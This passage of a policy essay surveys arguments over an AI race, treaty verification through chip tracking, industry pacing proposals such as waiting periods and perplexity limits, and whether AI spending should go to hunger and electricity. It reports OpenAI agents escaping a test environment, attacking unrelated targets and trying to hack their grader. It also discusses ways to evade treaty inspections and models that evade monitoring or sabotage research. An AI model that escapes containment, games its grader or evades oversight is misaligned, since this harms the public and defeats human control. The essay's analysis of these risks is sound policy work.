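Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that finishing first would bring world domination. A country might need AI far more advanced than its rival's, and the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project before then. If AI improved itself very quickly, the lead might grow faster, but humans would also be more likely to lose control.

These corrections alone don't make holding back the better choice. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma after the costs rise. After the prize shrinks, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. Only the last correction produces a trust game, and it rests on the claim that countries could gain a lot from working together, for example by sharing safety research and lowering the risk of war. Someone who doubts that the United States and China can cooperate would reject that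 step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, not their size, so the table can't show how much trust a government would need.

They also argued in 2025 that a race had not yet begun, pointing out that governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI and that researchers still moved freely between countries. They warned that a country that started a race might push its rival into joining. That warning is harder to act on now that Trump treats AI as a race to be won.

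Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development has no finish line, so no lasting victory is possible. To make a lead permanent, the United States would have to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation. They acknowledge that a few leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill, while advances in AI spread through published papers, access to the models and staff who change jobs. Arbel and Tokson want governments to weigh the costs and benefits of regulating AI, as they do with medicines or cars, but don't call for a halt. They think agreements become easier to imagine once people stop talking about a race.

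These arguments are in some tension, since Katzke and Futerman assume a decisive advantage and Arbel and Tokson say there won't be one. They can still be combined, because racing for a decisive advantage invites war, and there's little reason to rush for a small, temporary one. But a government might expect something in between, such as several years of better weapons and faster growth. That would be worth having, but perhaps not worth a war for its rivals to prevent. None of these authors shows that racing for such an advantage would be irrational, although the risk of losing control would remain.

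### Following the chips

Even governments that would rather hold back need to know that their rivals are holding back too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking this, all of which rely on controlling AI chips. Inspectors would have to track new chips, watch the ones in known data centres, and find any that are hidden.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the special memory that AI chips use. Inspectors could follow each chip from these factories to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today, and think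 nobody will be able to build a secret factory for such chips for some years.

In a registered data centre, inspectors could monitor the machines in person and through tamper-proof cameras, while meters recorded how much power the machines used. Inspectors could also rerun some of the owner's declared work to check whether the results matched. If doubts remained, the owner could switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm it. This is crude but reliable, though it also stops any useful work the chips were doing.

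Hidden data centres are much harder to find. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, think further work could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs a row of cooling towers that looks odd beside such a small building. In a test, one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres, because millions of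 ordinary businesses use as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed if its owner is actively hiding it.

This leaves a large gap between what MIRI's treaty would allow and what inspectors could find. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, which helps explain why the treaty would allow them. But 1,000 hidden chips would reach it in a month, and 10,000 in about three days.

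A higher limit would be easier to enforce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets the limit at 10²⁵ operations, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) at 10²⁷. To reach 10²⁷, a cheat with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years, and one with 100,000 would need more than nine months, which would give spies and whistleblowers time to notice. But companies could also legally train much more capable models. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to make a dangerous one, so any limit is partly a guess.

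### What inspectors could use today

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart found that governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Most of the other methods they studied needed years of research. One of the more promising is a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what it's doing. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

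They also like the simpler idea of limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. A chatbot's answers contain very little data, but chips in different places have to exchange a great deal to train a model together. Such a limit would therefore let people use AI but make it impractical to train a large model across many small sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check whether countries are complying. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Governments could use these human sources with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team. Cheats could probably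 get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The paper offers a plausible solution to every problem it identifies, which is encouraging, but a proposed solution is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived an attack by a major intelligence agency.

Little had changed two years after Scher and Thiergart wrote. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) found early work on monitoring chips but wrote that the technology still had to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. A treaty signed soon would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and off switches.

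The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than most weapons. A government could train its largest models in separate buildings from its military computers, so inspectors would have no reason to see the military ones. But a rival would still want to check that the military buildings contained no secret training project, and Peter Barnett warns that governments may refuse to allow such checks.

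Inspections could also give governments dangerous powers over their own citizens, since officials would track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk and suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers. They argue that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

### How the limits could wear away

Better training methods are the most serious problem for a long halt because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year, and Peter Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. At the sixtyfold rate, this would happen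 in just over a year.

In *Keep the Future Human*, an international agency would lower the limit as methods improve. But inspectors would then have to search for smaller sites, which they are least likely to find. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, even though they call this "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for interviews and whistleblowers to be useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that published work on such checks could also help people evade them.

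Restrictions on human researchers will matter less as AI does more of the research, and it already does some. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run a copy of it. If that copy could discover better training methods, inspectors would have to monitor even very small groups of chips. MIRI's draft treaty was meant to stop development before AI could automate research, so this objection has grown stronger since 2025. The replies make it plausible that a moratorium could hold for several years, but they are much less convincing for one meant to last several decades.

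Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a related problem because they trail the best closed models by only months. If a company builds a dangerous model, a free one of similar ability may follow before governments have decided what to do. Finke also puts China only about seven months behind the United States. Supporters of a treaty can reply that the makers of open-weight models need large data centres too, so a limit on training would bind them as well. The treaty also bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ operations, which would limit how far people could improve downloaded models.

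None of this would help if a dangerous model was already public. The leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can recall the copies.

Developers can also copy a model by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation makes it very hard for one company or country to stay ahead, but it's less of a threat to a joint halt, because followers can copy only what the leaders have built.

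Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so outsiders can't judge the state of AI from the products on sale. Peter Barnett proposes requiring companies to report what their models can do and protecting employees who speak out. Another proposal is to place evaluators inside the companies. Monitoring data centres would reveal a large training run even if the company didn't plan to release the model.

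But it wouldn't reveal a model that a company had finished before the treaty began. The company could promise to delete the model, but developers make many copies during training, and no one knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Governments would then have to monitor every group of chips able to run the model, which is far harder than preventing anyone from training it.

Peter Barnett concludes that governments should prepare now even if they don't yet want a halt, because nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance. Governments could require new chips to report their location, keep chip-making equipment in few countries, and limit chip purchases by small buyers, who could instead rent computing power from large data centres. These steps would cost fairly little and wouldn't slow AI research by themselves.

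### Stopping a cheat

To stop a secret project once it's found, Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, let countries disrupt the project by other means. Katzke and Futerman doubt that governments would often need to go that far, because they see the race as a trust game, in which nobody gains by cheating while the others comply. That's true of governments that fear superintelligence as much as Katzke and Futerman do. A less fearful government might cheat and would need a stronger deterrent.

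*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes a way to stop the race without a treaty. It is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each major power would threaten to wreck any rival project that came close to superintelligence, preferably through covert sabotage or cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. If every government believed the threat, none would start such a project. Katzke and Futerman see the temptation to attack a rival's data centres as a danger of racing, whereas MAIM would use the threat of such attacks to discourage racing.

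Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could work for a while, but they identify several dangers. AI may help companies fix the weaknesses that hackers and saboteurs rely on, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there, and the conflict could become nuclear. Both sides would also need to agree roughly on which projects were worth attacking, and the answer would keep changing as the technology improved. Sabotage wouldn't stop researchers from finding better training methods, so projects might eventually no longer need a large data centre that anyone could target. Governments that expected attacks might also train their AI systems to fight rivals and seek power, which could make the systems harder to control.

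They don't reject the idea completely, because an AI race could also lead to nuclear war, and a few years of deterrence might give governments time to negotiate. But the threats could create enough hostility to make negotiations impossible. Deterrence also requires much of the same information as a treaty, since a government has to know where its rival's largest projects are and how far they have got. Under a treaty it could send inspectors, but under MAIM it would have to rely on spies and satellites when deciding whether to attack.

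## The case for slowing the race without stopping it

In 2026 some of the people building the most capable AI began to argue for slowing its development. Most of them rejected a halt, and hoped a slower pace would remove much of the danger while demanding less from rivals than a halt would.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed in July. Its signatories were specifically worried about "automated AI development", in which AI does the research that produces its successors. Senior executives signed alongside their staff, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In a statement that Zvi reproduces,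 OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but expected the need to slow down to arise only "at some point in the future".

By September, Anthropic's chief executive thought that point had come. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. Amodei believed this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

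The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. The agents worked as a swarm, attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could spread across the entire internet through hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast rests on a single serious case, though he noted milder incidents at other companies, including his own.

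Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
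3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. In practice this mainly means China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Embedded evaluators would let a company's rivals check its promise to slow down, though they don't slow the company down themselves. The second step needs government help because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. The third step is the hardest, and Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it negotiates.

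### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 made little sense then, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, and could not deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can investigate why and test remedies. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

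Researchers can study a dangerous behaviour more easily once it exists, but alignment research is only one use for a delay. Governments could have spent a pause in 2023 writing laws and developing ways to inspect data centres, and neither would have required a more capable model. The same argument would also justify postponing a pause every year, since next year's models will teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei must therefore also claim that the critical level is now close, which is why the speed of self-improvement matters so much to his case.

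In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed people could build AI safely. The concern about authoritarian states is mainly an argument against a halt that leaves China out.

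### Three ways to set a speed limit

Amodei's November essay outlined a law that would make companies assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. It would also pace AI development in general and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under the most concrete of these limits, a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

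As a rough calculation, suppose six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from AI beyond human control. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, which is near the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two". The true delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Companies might also try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model.

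A waiting period would, however, slow progress most when progress is fastest. If companies take a year to produce each generation of models, a 60-day wait makes little difference, but if AI cuts that to a month, the wait is twice as long as the work. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, makes this point about its own version of the rule. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group published shortly after the July letter, proposes letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research. The group suggests that even people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept such a rule, because if they are right, it would do little to hold companies back. The rule would also delay the moment when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

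Another option is to limit how companies use their computing power. They might have to use 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly everything produced with the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be paying for research its competitors could also use.

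The group would prefer to limit risk directly, if governments could do it well. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work would lead to catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%. In the group's example, the risk is roughly the same if the United States slows down alone while staying ahead of China, and 75% if it continues at full speed. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

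### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind. But Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

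They did suggest a yardstick, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it has learned to do this. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th piece of a text that is *N* pieces long, its loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N),

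and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and receive rewards for success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports the scores Kaplan used to show this, which come from Anthropic's internal index of general ability:

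| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also expected such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

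Kaplan also objected that companies could easily cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite, and it would look useless. Auditors would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones.

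Larsen and his co-authors, who work at the AI Futures Project, also worry about what they call overhang. Researchers could keep discovering better methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. If the limit lapsed, or one company broke it, AI might quickly advance to nearly where it would have been without the limit. Almost every way of slowing AI has this problem, including waiting periods. They still support a perplexity limit, because the delay would be real even if some of it were later lost, and because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. They would also prefer to limit research into better training methods.

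Kaplan's alternative is to track loss alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would be harder to game than a single number, but companies would have more to argue about when the measures gave different results. For a first limit, one crude number that auditors check may be more useful than a better set of measures that nobody has agreed on.

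### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed fictional history of a slowdown that the group calls Plan A. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, according to Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

The two countries make all AI research public, so each can see what the other is doing and dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. They also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear deterrence that targets computing power. Development then continues slowly in many places at once. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the world economy might still double every year.

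Openness would remove one of the main reasons for racing, since no country would need to fear a rival's secret breakthrough. But it would also give the best methods to anyone with hidden chips. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would restrict such research because better methods make cheating easier. Plan A also asks the leading companies to give away the knowledge that their investors are paying for.

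Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend the plan but do not predict that governments will adopt it. They wrote it as a story because they think many policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. This method is good at exposing gaps, but it can't show that two suspicious governments would sign. The plan's 2029 agreement might also come too late if AI takes over all AI research by 2028, as leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect.

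### What companies and governments actually did

Every step that directly slowed AI development in 2026 was a company's own decision. OpenAI paused training after the July incident. In September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic announced two delays in November. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This wait could grow over time, according to the Straits Times article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). The pretraining delay is longer for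 now, but it applies only once, while the 14-day wait is meant to recur.

Governments did less. On 29 September the White House issued a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei describes as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Companies can ignore the accord, and evaluators do not limit how fast they develop AI. During a Chinese state visit that month, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

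No federal law limited the speed of AI development. Amodei's proposal was still an early outline at the end of November, and Republican leaders had already ruled out a moratorium. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it lets them develop AI as fast as they choose. American officials did delay some releases in 2026. The delays kept models from customers but did not necessarily stop companies from using them in their own research.

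Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and plans to bring in several organisations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the evaluators monitor how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

An early test of outside access had mixed results. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who wants to slow the race, but removing the evidence means that outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement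 on trust.

### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to the December 2026 Axios report *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry instead, often by keeping out competitors. Critics of the industry have similar suspicions. Scientific American noted that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse, although it does not oppose safety talks and suggests how to structure them.

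The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but thinks sincerity isn't enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself. In a summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the comparison between METR and bank supervisors, because the government can punish banks that don't listen to their supervisors and METR has no such power.

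Amodei replies that Anthropic has long supported regulation, even when it was accused of regulatory capture, and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. That account comes from an interested party, so it can't settle the matter. But a company that sincerely feared AI would also want rules that bound its rivals, because otherwise it would lose ground by being careful. It is therefore more useful to ask whom each rule would favour than what motivates its supporters. Letting rivals agree on their speed could protect them from competition, so a government would need to supervise any agreement closely. A waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, which makes it a poor way to keep out small competitors. Karpf's objection that evaluators would lack legal powers is harder to answer, and Amodei partly concedes it by proposing to write the evaluators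 into law.

The Chinese suspicion that the plan is meant to preserve an American lead has some support in Amodei's own claim that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He could answer that its lead is what allows the United States to slow down, and that China would also suffer if anyone lost control of AI. But China would still have to slow down while accepting second place and continued limits on its chips. Plan A offers China more, because it would let Chinese companies catch up.

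American officials who refuse a moratorium have the opposite worry, that the United States would lose its lead. Supporters of pacing can reply that they aren't asking for a moratorium, but a legal waiting period could have the same effect. If China is about seven months behind, as Finke estimates, two or three waits of 60 to 90 days could use up most of that lead. The AI Futures Project answers that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to copy, but that would probably only reduce the loss.

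People who want a halt think pacing is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Over the six generations of models he imagines, the waits would add only 84 days.

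Anthropic calls the wait a small first step and an experiment, so it is fairer to judge Amodei by the longer wait he wants in law. Häggström would still want the car to stop. Driving slowly is safe only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake, and pacing likewise depends on evaluators recognising a dangerous model before it does serious harm. METR's work at Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that they can. Even with unusual access, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This favours Häggström's argument, but governments that imposed a halt would face the same difficulty when deciding whether it was safe to lift it.

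## The case for putting food and electricity first

Even a slower AI race would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and many people think money on that scale should first go to those who lack food or electricity. Their objection is about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource, so it would apply even if AI were perfectly safe.

### Who makes the claim

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a July 2026 speech that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He called public investment in AI for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. *UN hopes AI tech can aid the starving as funding collapses*, a news agency report in New Vision, contrasted the billion-dollar deals at an AI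 summit in New Delhi with "record hunger and shrinking donor support". The journalist Karen Hao goes further in *Empire of AI* (2025), comparing AI companies to colonial empires that grew rich on other people's land and labour.

Yet the UN officials among them don't ask for money to be moved from AI to food. Guterres wants a $3 billion fund to help developing countries get access to AI (UN Geneva, 2026). At the New Delhi summit, Carl Skau, deputy head of the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), said "We are struggling everywhere" but hoped AI would make the agency's money go further (Free Malaysia Today, *UN looks to AI to help the starving amid shrinking funding*, 2026).

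*The Hidden Footprint and Opportunity of AI’s Economic Promise* (2026), from the UN's development agency, UNDP, makes the most sweeping comparison. It puts the investment AI needs at "a magnitude more" than the shortfall in funding for the UN's 2030 development goals, but gives no figures. That is hard to believe, since the UN usually estimates the shortfall at about $4 trillion a year, several times what the largest AI investors spend. In any case, UNDP concludes that poor countries should adopt AI more widely.

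UN officials direct their blunter demand at governments that buy weapons. In his message for 2026, published in the United Nations' *UN Chief to world leaders*, Guterres asked leaders to get their "priorities straight". The UN added that ending hunger by 2030 would cost $93 billion a year, less than 4% of military spending. Applied to AI, the argument is that a few companies could end hunger for a fraction of what they spend on AI, so they should do that first.

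### The arithmetic

About 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, were chronically hungry in 2025, according to UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). The number has fallen for three years in a row. The "record hunger" in the news report is acute hunger, which threatened 318 million people in 2026, more than twice the 2019 number.

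In 2024, 655 million people had no electricity, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa (World Bank, 2026). Progress there has nearly stalled because the population is growing so fast. Worldwide, 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million, according to SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030*.

The WFP also puts the cost of ending hunger by 2030 at $93 billion a year. Tracking SDG7's *The Outlook for SDG 7*, by the World Bank, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and other agencies, estimates that universal electricity access by 2030 would cost $45 billion a year. That would pay for power stations, lines and solar kits, and connect 110 million people a year at roughly $410 each.

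The four largest AI investors expect far more capital spending, meaning spending on long-lasting buildings and equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their October forecasts for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, which had forecast $130–145 billion in its July results (Meta, 2026). The forecasts total $720–740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. That total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

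| | Cost per year | Share of the four companies' spending | Days of their spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending hunger by 2030 | $93 billion | 13% | 46.5 |
| Electricity for everyone by 2030 | $45 billion | 6% | 22.5 |
| Both | $138 billion | 19% | 69 |
| The WFP's planned work in 2026 | $13 billion | 2% | 6.5 |

By this measure, the companies had spent enough for both goals by about 10 March. The figures are rough because Amazon's spending includes warehouses and the total leaves out every other AI investor.

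Comparisons like this are easy to get wrong. UN Geneva's *Ending world hunger costs less than 1% of military spending*, for example, gets its percentage by comparing one year of spending on the hunger programme with ten years of military budgets.

Wider totals for AI spending cause a different problem, because they mix customers' payments with investment. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI spending could reach $2.5 trillion in 2026. Gartner's categories include software, consultancy and cybersecurity as well as data centres. If a bank pays Microsoft for an AI service and Microsoft buys chips to run it, both payments can appear in the total. Much of the $2.5 trillion is therefore what customers pay for AI rather than money that investors could have put elsewhere.

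### Why the price of ending hunger varies so much

The $93 billion appears to come from *Ending Hunger by 2030*, by von Braun, Chichaibelu and colleagues. The paper ranks ten measures that could work by 2030, such as school meals and cash payments to poor families, by the cost of lifting one person out of hunger for a year. It finds that if the cheapest measures are used first, helping 500 million people would cost $27 billion a year, and helping about 700 million would cost $93 billion. That is an average of $54 a year for each of the first 500 million people and about $330 for each of the next 200 million.

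The deadline affects the cost almost as much. With 2040 as the target, ending hunger for the same 700 million people would cost $21 billion a year, because there would be time for slower and cheaper measures such as crop research and small irrigation schemes. In 2020, when the 2030 deadline was ten years away, the estimate was $30 billion. Waiting looks cheaper only because the estimate leaves out the harm of ten more years of hunger.

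*Modelling the additional investment needed to end hunger* (El Harty and Smaller, 2024) compares eight estimates with different goals, ranging from $86 billion to more than $4 trillion. The lowest covers only nutrition goals, such as reducing stunting in children. The highest also includes transforming farming and making healthy diets affordable to three billion people.

Studies that aim to "end hunger" define that goal differently. Some bring hunger down to zero, while others stop when 3%, 5% or even 10% of a country's people are still undernourished. One reason to stop above zero is that the UN's food agency doesn't consider national estimates below 2.5% reliable enough to publish. But the threshold greatly affects how many people remain hungry. One plan costing $11 billion a year would leave 310 million people hungry.

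Cost estimates also depend on whose spending they include. Ceres2030 (2020), a project that estimated the cost of ending hunger, is often cited for its figure of an extra $14 billion a year. That figure covers only donors, who were already giving $12 billion a year. Poor countries would have to raise another $19 billion a year themselves.

Depending on the estimate, the four companies' spending could pay for "ending hunger" more than 60 times over or barely once. The $93 billion estimate is a reasonable middle figure, but it is dated. It assumed that the extra spending would start in 2025, which suggests the annual cost is now higher, but the number of hungry people has fallen since, which suggests it is lower. It also doesn't allow for extreme events such as sieges. Money buys food quickly where markets work, but an army besieging a city can block deliveries regardless of funding.

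### Whether the money would move

Comparing AI spending with the cost of ending hunger shows that the world could afford to end hunger, but not that the money would go to hungry people if AI companies stopped spending it. For that to happen, someone would have to be able to move the money from one use to the other.

Most AI money is private investment, and investors expect it back with a profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in April that AI was "delivering strong growth", pointing to record revenue and a $462 billion backlog of cloud orders, according to Fortune (2026). It expected to spend significantly more in 2027. The return is far from certain. Meta's operating profit had fallen 37% in a year when Mark Zuckerberg said in the company's third-quarter results that "our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). Investors who lost faith in AI would look for something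 more profitable, and providing food to people who can't pay for it would not make a profit. Without AI, some of the money wouldn't exist, because companies borrow it against the income they expect from AI.

Suppose the four companies cut $100 billion from their plans and gave it to shareholders. Americans donate roughly 2% of their income to charity, and about 6% of that money goes to international causes. If the shareholders behaved like average Americans, international charities would receive about $120 million, or roughly one dollar in every 800.

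In *What $1.5 trillion for the Pentagon could fund instead*, Semler (2026) compares the same $93 billion with the military budget that President Trump requested for 2027, and estimates a fair American share at $29.5 billion a year, about 2% of the request. The comparison works better for military spending than for data centres because Congress votes on both weapons and aid and could move money between them, while no single body decides between Google's data centres and school meals in Niger.

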